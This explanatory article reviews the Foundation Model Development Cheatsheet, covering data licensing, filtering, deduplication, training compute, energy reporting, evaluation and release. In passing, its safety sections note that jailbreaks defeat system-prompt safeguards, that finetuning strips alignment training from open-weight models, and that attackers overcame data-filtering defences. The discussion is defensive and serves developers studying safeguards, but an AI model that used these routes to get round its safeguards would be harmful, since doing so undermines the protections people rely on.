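# The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet

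## What the Cheatsheet is and how its entries were chosen

The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet is a public website, accompanied by a review paper, that lists more than 250 tools and resources for people who build foundation models. A foundation model is trained on large amounts of broad data, and others then adapt it to many uses. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and some image generators and speech recognisers. Developers usually train these models in two steps. The first, pretraining, costs by far the most. In this step, the model learns from very large collections of text, images or recordings, often copied straight from the web. Finetuning is a later and much smaller round of training that adapts the pretrained model to a task or makes it better at following instructions.

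Many of the Cheatsheet's intended readers publish what they build, and the terms "open-weight" and "open-source" are easy to confuse. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights). It is open-source only if the developer also releases it under a licence that meets the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) stresses the difference because a downloadable model may well have a licence that falls short of that standard.

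### What a developer finds

The website *Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* by Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, hosted by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), sorts its entries into categories that run from finding data to releasing a finished model. Each entry is one tool, dataset, guide or paper with a short note on what it does, and usually with tags for the kinds of data it suits. *8 Data Deduplication Resources for Foundation Models* is a typical category page. It opens with advice that removing repeated material from training data shrinks the dataset and makes a model less likely to memorise boilerplate, copyrighted text and personal information, but that developers should check whether duplicates harm or help in their own case. It then lists eight entries, including a Google code repository for removing duplicates from language datasets and a toolkit built to do the same for datasets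 of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The paper covers the same material at greater length. For each stage of development, it adds a box of recommended practices, such as inspecting data by hand and not assuming that more data is better, and a critical review in which Longpre and colleagues describe what the available tools lack. A summary table compares common practice with what they would like to see.

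### Why the authors made it

Longpre and colleagues wanted to make resources for building foundation models easier to find. The number of people building these models had grown quickly, and so had the supply of software and guides, but practice was immature and many excellent resources went unused because developers did not know about them. Literature surveys already existed for many of the topics, so the team surveyed working tools and included papers only where they guide a decision that a developer has to make.

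EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes open language models, also wanted the Cheatsheet to teach newcomers. When announcing it, the group said that the technical side of model building already gets plenty of attention. It wanted newcomers to learn responsible practice and release management alongside training, and to develop the habit of documenting their work.

The same announcement lists three fully documented models that came before the Cheatsheet. EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of language models, in April 2023 and describes it as the first whose entire technical pipeline outsiders could obtain and reproduce. The LLM360 project released Amber later that year, and Ai2 then released OLMo. EleutherAI argues for such releases because nobody can hold a developer to account for design decisions the developer never disclosed, and independent auditors cannot assess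 a model's harms accurately without seeing the whole pipeline. A small team that wants to follow these examples still has to find data tools, training code, documentation templates and advice on licences, and the Cheatsheet is meant to help with that search.

### Who made it, and when

The Cheatsheet is a joint project, though that announcement could make it look like EleutherAI's own. Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and Aviya Skowron are the only three of the paper's 23 authors who list EleutherAI as their affiliation. Four authors are marked as equal contributors: Biderman, Shayne Longpre of MIT (also the paper's contact), Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) and Luca Soldaini of Ai2. On the website, Longpre and colleagues name twelve institutions: Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, MIT, Google, Princeton, Stanford, the University of Washington, the University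 of California Santa Barbara, University College London, MLCommons (a benchmarking consortium) and Masakhane (a community that works on African languages). A grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, paid for part of the three EleutherAI authors' work and is the only funding acknowledged in the paper.

Ai2's *Contributors* page lists who curated each topic. Nay San led on speech and Gabriel Ilharco on vision. Alon Albalak, Kyle Lo and Soldaini handled data cleaning. Peter Henderson, Sayash Kapoor and Sasha Luccioni covered environmental impact, and Maribeth Rauh, Laura Weidinger and Bertie Vidgen covered risks and harms. Five people worked on licences, and Kevin Klyman handled usage monitoring alone. Longpre and Soldaini built the website with Justin Riddiough, who is not among the paper's authors.

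The website opened in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 June 2024 and revised it on 26 June, on 3 September and, for the last time, on 17 February 2025. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe even the February 2025 version as a sample dated to March 2024, and its benchmarks of model capability are those in common use in December 2023.

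### How the curators chose

Longpre and colleagues first divided model development into stages, deliberately including work that developers often skip, such as writing documentation, estimating environmental impact and evaluating harms. They then assigned authors by expertise to stages, or to one kind of data across several stages. Each author searched their area for tools, for literature that directly guides development decisions, and for frameworks or standards.

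Some areas have far too many candidates to list. Model training alone has thousands of code repositories. To cut the field down, the authors weighed five considerations:

- how popular the tool is on Hugging Face or on GitHub, where developers share code;
- how helpful it seems as a development tool;
- how extensive and how good its documentation is;
- what insight it brings to the development process;
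- in some cases, whether a useful resource has received less attention than it deserves.

Two Ai2 sources give shorter versions of this list. The site's overview page, *Foundation Model Resources*, mentions usefulness, documentation quality and community awareness. The instructions for contributors in *The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* on GitHub list helpfulness, documentation and insight, but not popularity. Anyone may propose an entry through a form or by submitting a change to the site's code, and the maintainers review it for relevance and quality.

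Longpre and colleagues call their criteria "incomplete and subjective", but rigorous enough for a thorough and useful compilation, which seems fair. The criteria leave room for expert judgement, which a newcomer lacks. A curator can leave out a popular tool with poor documentation, or include an obscure one that fills a need. The last criterion has visibly shaped the list. Seven of the entries in Ai2's *17 Finetuning Data Catalogs for Foundation Models* are catalogues for the languages of Africa, India, Indonesia, South-East Asia or the Arabic-speaking world. A ranking by downloads would probably have placed these catalogues far down the list.

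Because the selection process leaves so much to judgment, a place on the list is only a recommendation. Tools could be favored for being popular or for being neglected, so those two criteria exclude very little, and selection depends mostly on perceived helpfulness. The paper gives no thresholds or relative weights for the criteria, reports no tests comparing the tools, and includes no record of rejected candidates. A second team following the same steps could reasonably produce a different list, and a tool may be absent only because nobody came across it.

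Some curators also helped to choose entries in categories that include their own work. Soldaini helped to choose the data-cleaning tools and is the lead author of Dolma, whose toolkit the paper recommends. Albalak worked on the same category, where the paper points to his method for mixing data sources. Biderman helped to choose the pretraining code, which includes GPT-NeoX, a library she co-wrote. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field where the experts build the tools, and all three entries may well deserve their places, but the paper states no rule for such cases.

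### Scope

The Cheatsheet is for small and mid-sized developers (academic groups, startups and research labs), whether they pretrain a model from scratch or only finetune one. Longpre and colleagues say that organisations with large user bases, such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, should follow stricter practices fitted to their products. The Cheatsheet covers text, vision and speech models but not the specific products built on them, so a team building a medical product, for instance, will need additional tools and precautions.

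The Cheatsheet deliberately includes some entries that contradict each other, where its authors thought developers should know that the community is divided. They rely on the notes to give the context. They did not vet the software for security, and they remind users to check each tool themselves.

### Stages, categories and counts

The paper has 22 categories across seven stages. The website has 21 because one page covers both of the paper's environmental categories. Most category pages print a total, and the table uses a hand count for the rest.

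| Stage | Category | Entries | Count and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Pretraining data | 39 | Ai2, no date |
| | Finetuning data catalogs | 17 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| Data preparation | Search and exploration | 7 | by hand from Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Cleaning, filtering and mixing | 17 | Ai2, no date |
| | Deduplication | 8 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Decontamination (removing test questions from training data) | 7 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
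| | Auditing | 11 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| Data documentation and release | Data documentation | 7 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Data governance | 9 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| Model training | Pretraining code | 10 | Ai2, 5 June 2026 |
| | Finetuning code | 12 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Efficiency and resource allocation | 5 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Educational resources | 6 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| Environmental impact | Estimating impact; effective use of resources | 12 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
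| Model evaluation | Capabilities | 25 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Harm taxonomies (ordered lists of kinds of harm) | 26 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Risk evaluation | 24 | Ai2, 2 April 2026 |
| Model release and monitoring | Model documentation | 5 | Ai2, 25 May 2026 |
| | Reproducibility | 8 | Ai2, 5 June 2026 |
| | Licences | 15 | by hand, no date |
| | Usage monitoring | 9 | by hand from Ai2, 5 June 2026 |

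The figures add up to 279, but there are fewer distinct resources because some appear in more than one category. The site lists Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, under both finetuning data catalogs and deduplication. It lists FinetuneDB, a platform for customising models, under both finetuning data and usage monitoring.

The tags for kinds of data also need care, since one entry can carry several. Croissant is tagged for text, vision, speech, video and tabular data. The 17 finetuning catalogs have 29 tags in total, 12 for text, 12 for speech, three for vision and one each for video and tabular data. A resource may also carry a tag for a kind of data it wasn't designed for. Of the 26 harm taxonomies, 25 have a speech tag, although Longpre and colleagues complain that work on taxonomies concentrates on text-only models. The speech tag probably means that a developer could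 apply the taxonomy to speech.

### Four general findings

Compiling the list also gave the authors a view of the whole field, which they condensed into four findings. These are the judgements of experienced curators. The entry counts cannot serve as independent support for them, because the same people chose the entries and sometimes favoured neglected areas on purpose. Longpre and colleagues conclude that:

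- tools for sourcing data, evaluating models and monitoring their use fall badly short of ethical and practical needs, often because they lack documentation, do not resemble real use or misreport licences;
- evaluations of safety, capabilities and environmental impact lack reproducibility and transparency;
- English and text still receive far more attention than other languages and other kinds of data, at every stage of development;
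- developers need ways to evaluate whole systems, meaning the model together with its filters, interface and setting of use, because tests of the model alone miss the context in which people will use it.

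## From raw data to a trained model

Suppose a small team wants to pretrain an English language model with 1 billion parameters and release it for others to adapt. Most of the Cheatsheet's advice for this team is about work done before training, because a model trained on bad data is expensive to correct.

### Sources and licences

For text, Longpre and colleagues start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from datasets that others have already cleaned, such as C4 and Dolma. They prefer well-documented datasets because the makers' choices about selection and formatting shape the model. For finetuning, they recommend catalogues such as Hugging Face Datasets, the largest, but tell developers to check each licence with the original authors. By their account, 65% of the dataset licences on Hugging Face are missing or wrong.

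The figure comes from an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group to which Longpre belongs. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 finetuning text datasets from 44 popular collections. Annotators gathered every licence reported for a dataset, then looked for one that its creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the datasets into four classes: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, and unspecified. Hugging Face's licence label matched the annotators' class for only 35% of the datasets.

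For 48% of the datasets, the auditors found a licence but Hugging Face showed none, and for another 17% Hugging Face showed a licence of the wrong class. In most of the remaining cases, neither Hugging Face nor the auditors had a licence to report. Hugging Face showed a licence of the right class for only 14% of the datasets. Contributors often seem to have applied the code's licence to the data.

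However, the audit did not sample all of Hugging Face. Five large collections supplied 92% of the datasets it examined, so a few uploaders' habits could affect the result considerably. The audit also left out pretraining data, where the licence problem is different. Dolma, for example, has an open licence that covers the collection but not the documents in it, whose authors keep their copyright.

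In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining dataset that avoids this problem. The team, which includes five of the Cheatsheet's authors, collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They dropped sources where they suspected "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand because a marker may apply only to a single image on the page.

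They also tested how much this caution lowers performance, at a scale close to the small team's. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed datasets on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered dataset of unlicensed web text, scored higher on most benchmarks, though the Common Pile model did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. The Common Pile model was weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because few blogs and hobby sites carry open licences. A team can therefore train on data with clean provenance with a moderate loss of performance, at least in English.

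The provenance of finetuning data remains poor. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2025) extended the earlier audit to 3,916 datasets. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, had at least one source whose terms restrict commercial use, often because a company's model had generated it. Such restrictions also applied to 78% of the speech data and 99% of the video data. Courts have not settled how far these terms bind later users, so the team has to decide how much legal risk to accept.

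The same audit is relevant to the Cheatsheet's complaint about the focus on English and text. It found that public datasets now include more than 600 languages, but the languages' relative shares have barely changed since 2013. Organisations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text tokens, while those in Africa and South America produced under 0.2%. The Common Pile does little for other languages because Kandpal and colleagues filtered out non-English text.

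### Reading and cleaning the text

A team should examine its data before removing any of it. Longpre and colleagues suggest WIMBD and Infini-gram, which search very large datasets for exact phrases and show what is common in them. They also recommend reading individual documents, because overall statistics will not reveal a strange tone or a broken format.

Filtering usually begins with identifying each document's language. Most current tools for this build on FastText, a small and fast classifier. The Dolma toolkit and DataTrove then apply simple rules, such as deleting documents of fewer than five words. These rules take little compute but are brittle, so developers often add a trained classifier such as Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity. Kandpal and colleagues used most of these steps and also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders.

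Next comes deduplication. Developers can match documents in four ways:

- by web address;
- by hashing, which reduces each document to a short code that is quick to compare;
- by string metrics, which measure how much wording two documents share;
- by model representations, which compare documents by meaning.

The Cheatsheet recommends starting with deduplication methods that need little compute. Google's deduplication library and the Dolma toolkit are both easy to use. Kandpal and colleagues used Dolma, treating two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

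Mixing means deciding how much of each source to train on. It works best after deduplication because it deliberately repeats good sources. Developers commonly give extra weight to edited text such as books and Wikipedia. DoReMi and Online Data Mixing choose the weights automatically, but both are research code that a team would have to adapt.

Longpre and colleagues criticize developers for calling data "high-quality" without defining the term, and they ask for definitions tied to a subject or a set of tests. The Common Pile partly does this. Its makers trained a separate small model on each large source and weighted the source by that model's score. They also tried an automatic mixing tool, but it did no better than their own judgement. Their method defines "quality", but narrowly, since text that helps with something the benchmarks omit will get too little weight.

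### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Ai2's *Data Cleaning, Filtering, & Mixing Resources for Foundation Models* presents filtering as a way to train efficiently and to get data in the right languages, with little toxic content or personal information. Researchers have since tried filtering as a safeguard against misuse. Such a safeguard matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can finetune a downloaded copy and the developer cannot recall it.

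In *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check, and a small classifier can judge the rest. The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

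However, a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this with a second safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such material internally. None of their defences held when an attacker both finetuned the model and supplied the dangerous information.

Filtering whole documents also throws away harmless passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

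The small team probably shouldn't do this for a first general model of 1 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Filtering also takes a larger share of a small model's training compute. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83% of their training compute, but the compute it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. With the same text, the share for a 1-billion-parameter model would be nearly 6%.

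*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that larger developers are adopting data filtering and identifies accurate labelling at scale as the main obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists high costs and damage to the dataset's quality as obstacles. Some current filtering is still fairly general. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

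### Test questions in the training data

Decontamination keeps test questions out of the training data, so that a model doesn't score well just because it was trained on them. The tools resemble those for deduplication. BigCode, an open project on models for code, and CarperAI, an open research group, published scripts that use hashing to find near-matches between training documents and test questions.

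Test questions that leak into the training data can inflate a model's score. In an invented example, 100 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked. The model answers 60% of the 900 clean questions correctly (540) and 95% of the leaked ones (95). Its score is therefore 635 out of 1,000, or 63.5%, although its real accuracy is about 60%. A better model that scored 62% without training on any of the questions would rank below it.

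Test data can also leak into training through datasets that a team added deliberately. Kandpal and colleagues excluded the common-sense benchmark Winogrande from their comparison because it was among the task datasets in the Common Pile. Test makers can make leaks easier to detect by placing a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files. Developers can search for the string before training, and outsiders can later probe a finished model for signs that it learned the string.

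Longpre and colleagues then ask for an audit, which mostly means reading more of the data. Ai2's *Data Auditing Resources for Foundation Models* recommends auditing at several stages, because many published datasets have faults that their makers would have found by reading the data.

### Documentation and removal requests

The team should start its documentation when it starts collecting data. A data management plan, which some jurisdictions require, sets out the legal basis for collection, limits the data to what the project needs, and lets people see and control their data. The French data protection regulator's guidance sheets, listed in Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models*, cover these points under European privacy law. The team can describe the finished dataset in the Croissant format. The Data Provenance Initiative's tools can generate a summary of sources and licences,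 which saves a lot of work when a model uses hundreds of datasets.

People need a way to have their work or personal details removed from the data. BigCode's AmIinTheStack lets programmers check whether a code dataset includes their work and opt out of future versions. Its StarPII model finds personal information in code so that developers can replace it. A smaller project can at least publish a contact address for removal requests. Deleting a document from a hosted dataset does not remove it from a model already trained on it, so the team should honour opt-outs before training.

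### Training the model

The main advice on training is to reuse tested code. In a large run, many processors (GPUs) share the work, and an error may make the model worse without stopping the program. Ai2's *Pretraining Repositories for Foundation Model Training* lists GPT-NeoX, which developers have used at very large scale, and OpenLM, a minimal library for medium-sized models. OpenLM suits this team well because its developers have verified it up to 7 billion parameters and 256 GPUs, and it depends on little other software.

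The team must then decide how to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more text. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs, help by predicting how a model will improve with size and data. A common rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for this model.

The following rough estimates for that run are not from the Cheatsheet. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 83 hours, and eight of them would take about 10 hours. At 0.7 kilowatts per GPU, plus 20% for cooling and other overhead, the run would use about 70 kWh of electricity.

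Developers now often train small models on far more text than this. The 20-to-1 rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. The 1-billion-parameter model needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes, so its use would match its training compute after 60 billion tokens. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a small model for longer. Longpre and colleagues make the same point about environmental impact. Kandpal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 and 2 trillion tokens and compared them with Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. The table applies both ratios to the 1-billion-parameter model.

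| | 20 tokens per parameter | 4,500 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 20 billion tokens | 4.5 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²² |
| GPU-hours | 83 | 18,750 |
| Electricity | 70 kWh | 15,750 kWh |
| CO₂ on a grid at 0.4 kg per kWh | 28 kg | 6,300 kg |
| CO₂ on a grid at 0.05 kg per kWh | 3.5 kg | about 790 kg |

### Energy and carbon

The last two rows show why Longpre and colleagues want developers to report energy and carbon separately. The same run emits eight times as much carbon on the dirtier grid, although the model is no less efficient. From a carbon figure alone, a reader couldn't tell whether a developer had written more efficient code or rented a cleaner data centre. They also want the report to cover failed experiments, evaluation and expected use, all of which the table leaves out. CodeCarbon and Carbontracker give basic estimates from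 limited information. Cloud providers' dashboards are probably more accurate, but only their customers can use them.

The Cheatsheet sharply criticised the major AI services for disclosing nothing, as of 2024, about the energy a query uses. Some companies have since published figures. In August 2025, Google estimated that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent. At that rate, the small team's 70 kWh would power about 290,000 prompts. The estimate excludes image and video generation. Google also said that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year and emissions 44-fold, as Axios reported in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). By these figures, most of the drop in emissions came from using less energy.

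Other companies' disclosures are hard to compare with Google's. United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* cites a figure for water per query from OpenAI's chief executive, which has no published method, and a figure for water per page of text from the French developer Mistral. When Google published its estimate, CBS News noted that no regulation required companies to disclose such figures.

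Longpre and colleagues also called for a label like Energy Star, the US efficiency label for appliances, so that ordinary users could compare AI services. The AI Energy Score, launched in February 2025, comes closest so far. Salesforce built it with Hugging Face, the AI company Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, and the first release rated 166 models. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, the system tests open models automatically, and owners of closed models can have theirs tested in a secure environment.

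The label gives a model one to five stars for the GPU energy it uses on a given task. Hugging Face divides the range between the lowest and highest results into five equal bands and recalculates them at each update. A model can therefore lose a star without using more energy, and one very inefficient model could widen the range so much that most others get five stars. Comparing models by their watt-hours is safer. Developers of closed models can also choose not to take part.

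A second public comparison, the ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, covers newer open models. According to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026), the leaderboard's February 2026 version added problem-solving tasks for reasoning models. Both projects measure the energy models consume in use, so the small team would still have to measure the energy consumed by its own training run.

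## Testing a model and releasing it

The small team now has a trained model with 1 billion parameters and needs to find out what it can do. Ai2's *Resources for Model Evaluation Capabilities* advises developers to decide what the model is for, then choose tests to match. If the team expects others to adapt its model to summarise English documents, a summarisation test is more useful than a law exam. Longpre and colleagues add that developers should test for likely failures and misuse, because people will use a released model in ways nobody planned.

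### What changes a score

The Cheatsheet recommends running these tests in a public codebase such as EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. Anyone who knows which version of the Harness and which configuration file a developer used can repeat the test. Longpre and colleagues also want developers to publish evaluation scripts that outsiders can run, because a written description nearly always leaves something out. They list prompt format, decoding, metric and the set-up of any human review as choices that can change a score.

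Prompt format can greatly change a model's score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the "cloze" format, the model gets only the question, and the program checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. In the other format, the model also gets the lettered options and picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about what guessing would give, because it couldn't handle the lettered format even though it could answer many of the questions with cloze.

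A 1-billion-parameter model may well have the same trouble, so the team should try both formats before blaming its data. Biderman and colleagues suspect that researchers might have dismissed the dataset used to train GPT-NeoX as worthless if lettered prompts had been standard earlier.

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an answer, including how much randomness to allow and whether to combine several attempts. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give an example from Google's launch of Gemini Ultra. Google reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, after having the model reason step by step and combining several attempts. It compared this with a GPT-4 score obtained by ordinary prompting with five worked examples. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the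 86.4% reported for GPT-4.

Mai and Liang then ran MMLU on 25 models with nearly identical prompts, using Stanford's public HELM framework. All eight models available only as a service scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average and by 5.0 for Claude 2.1. Of the 17 downloadable models, 13 scored higher than reported. Developers of closed models may have tuned their prompts to get higher scores. The shared format may also have disadvantaged chat models, since Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the researchers told it to give a single letter. The scores alone don't show which of these explains the differences.

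Averaging MMLU scores over subjects instead of over questions shifts the result by several points, and papers often omit which method was used. Scores on small tests are also noisy. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends nearly 8 points either side, so a two-point improvement is very weak evidence that a model is better. The Harness reports standard errors by default.

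People who grade the answers should not know which model wrote each one, and they need a clear rubric and enough expertise. Both human and automated graders can favour an answer because it is longer.

A team comparing its model with others should rerun the tests itself instead of copying published scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced conflicting MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models to differences in test code. Tests with public code can still be gamed, and Biderman and colleagues report that some developers finetuned models to fit that leaderboard's exact format.

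### From a harm taxonomy to tests

Assessing risk starts with a harm taxonomy, which helps the team notice harms it would not have thought to test for. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* lists 26 taxonomies, which differ widely in scope. A broad one, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, would suit this team. Its six groups of risks include discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. A team whose model will handle personal records could add the taxonomy of 12 privacy risks, which is unusual in being based on reported incidents, 321 in all. Longpre and colleagues complain that many taxonomies merely sort existing benchmarks, so developers who use them may overlook harms that real users meet.

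Next, the team picks tests for the harms that matter most. Model Risk Cards, listed in Ai2's *Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models*, can help by describing how each risk leads to harm and giving example prompts and outputs. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts on severe harms such as suicide, child abuse and fraud. The team should pair it with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests.

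A hand count of the page's 24 entries shows what kinds of help it offers.

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Filters and moderation prompts | 8 |
| Bias, toxicity or factuality | 7 |
| Methods for provoking harmful output | 2 |
| Collections of other safety tests | 2 |
| Coverage of languages and cultures | 2 |
| Severe harms to individuals (SimpleSafetyTests) | 1 |
| Insecure code and help with cyberattacks | 1 |
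| Documentation of risks (Model Risk Cards) | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 0 |
| Autonomous action by a model | 0 |

A third of the entries are therefore tools for blocking harmful content, although the page is about evaluation. The two empty rows are more surprising. Five of the 26 taxonomies on the site's previous page explicitly name biological weapons or threats, and several name models that escape human control, but the evaluation page lists no dedicated test for either danger.

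The intended audience partly explains this. A model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to give anyone much help with a weapon, so the team can reasonably spend its time on other tests. But the Cheatsheet is also for people who finetune models. A startup can download a model hundreds of times larger than any it could afford to train, and finetuning may weaken the model's safeguards. That startup needs tests for dangerous capabilities and will have to look beyond the listed benchmarks, perhaps starting with the two collections.

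Official guidance has since put more weight on these dangers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Smaller releases also need some testing. An older guide from Partnership on AI, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, recommends that even developers of narrow, low-risk open models probe for new risks and publish their test methods and results. It also recommends checking whether someone could remove the safeguards by finetuning the model after release. The team's general-purpose language model is in a class that the guide treats as riskier.

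### Mitigations, and who can remove them

If the tests reveal problems, Longpre and colleagues describe three kinds of mitigation, in rough order from least to most effective:

- **Instructions in the system prompt**, the text a developer places before the user's message. OpenAI used this method to tell its image generator DALL-E 3 to avoid copyrighted characters. It needs no retraining, but users can often get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat safeguards.
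- **Alignment training**, which finetunes the model on preferences between possible answers. The preferences come from people or from another model. This changes the model's own behaviour, but later finetuning can undo it, even when the new data is harmless.
- **Filters outside the model**, which check requests, answers or both. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service are examples. A prompt that defeats the model's training must still get past a separate filter.

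The order comes from reasoning about how each method fails, and the paper reports no experiment comparing them. It also makes most sense when the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter or the system prompt, while removing alignment training takes at least a short finetuning run. For an open-weight release, the method ranked strongest is therefore among the easiest to remove. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested lasted longer than safeguards added after training.

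The team should still publish a recommended filter with its model. Most people who build on the model want it to behave well, and a ready-made filter saves them work. But the team shouldn't rely on the filter to stop someone determined to misuse the model.

### Testing systems and real use

Longpre and colleagues want developers to evaluate whole systems and not just models, partly because filters are important. Some harms also depend on information outside the model's input. For example, whether a polite email asking a colleague to open an attachment is harmless or criminal depends on the attachment.

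Standard tests can also mislead because they resemble school exams more than ordinary use. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which models that looked less biased on benchmarks still showed strong bias in practical settings such as medicine. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggest collecting real conversations, asking professionals to write tasks from their own field, and studying people as they use a system.

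A randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, released in 2025, shows how much the third remedy can reveal. About 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever methods they liked. A benchmark of medical knowledge would have missed this problem. The models dated from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

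Evaluators have gone further with the second remedy. OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, uses tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, and experts judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. The tasks are much closer to real work than exam questions, but most require a single finished product, so they can't show what happens when a user misunderstands an answer or leaves out an important fact.

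All of this is difficult for a small developer. Before release, the team has no users to observe. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat help, but they over-represent people who volunteer to share their chats. Open-ended answers are also hard to grade because two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising this are themselves language models. Above all, a team that releases weights cannot test systems that other people have yet to build.

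As a realistic compromise, a team can build one demonstration system for the model's main intended use and watch about a dozen people try it. The team can then publish the tasks and scripts so that developers who adapt the model can repeat the tests with their own filters and interface.

### Documentation and code

A release should include a model card, a standard document that describes what a model is for and how it performs. Longpre and colleagues want it to cover how to use the model, which uses to avoid, possible harms and the reasons for training decisions. Partnership on AI also asks for a "key ingredient list" that includes the architecture, computing power and approach to training data.

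The developer should also supply code that runs the model, and ideally the code for training and evaluation. Code that worked on the team's machines may fail on machines with different software versions. Tools such as Docker avoid most of these failures by packaging a program with the software it depends on. In the Cheatsheet authors' experience, the most widely adopted tools are both well documented and easy to run.

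### Choosing a licence

The licence sets out what others may do with the model, and the Cheatsheet includes both licences that restrict use and arguments against them. Ai2 lists six licences or templates that forbid certain uses, such as weapons development, malware or disinformation. The same page lists a lawyer's argument against such licences and another piece arguing that licensing is the wrong way to deal with AI risks.

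A use-restricted licence makes the most sense for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them. The licence at least states which uses the developer objects to, and a company concerned about lawsuits or its reputation may take notice. Partnership on AI recommends such a licence for openly released models where it suits the model's purpose.

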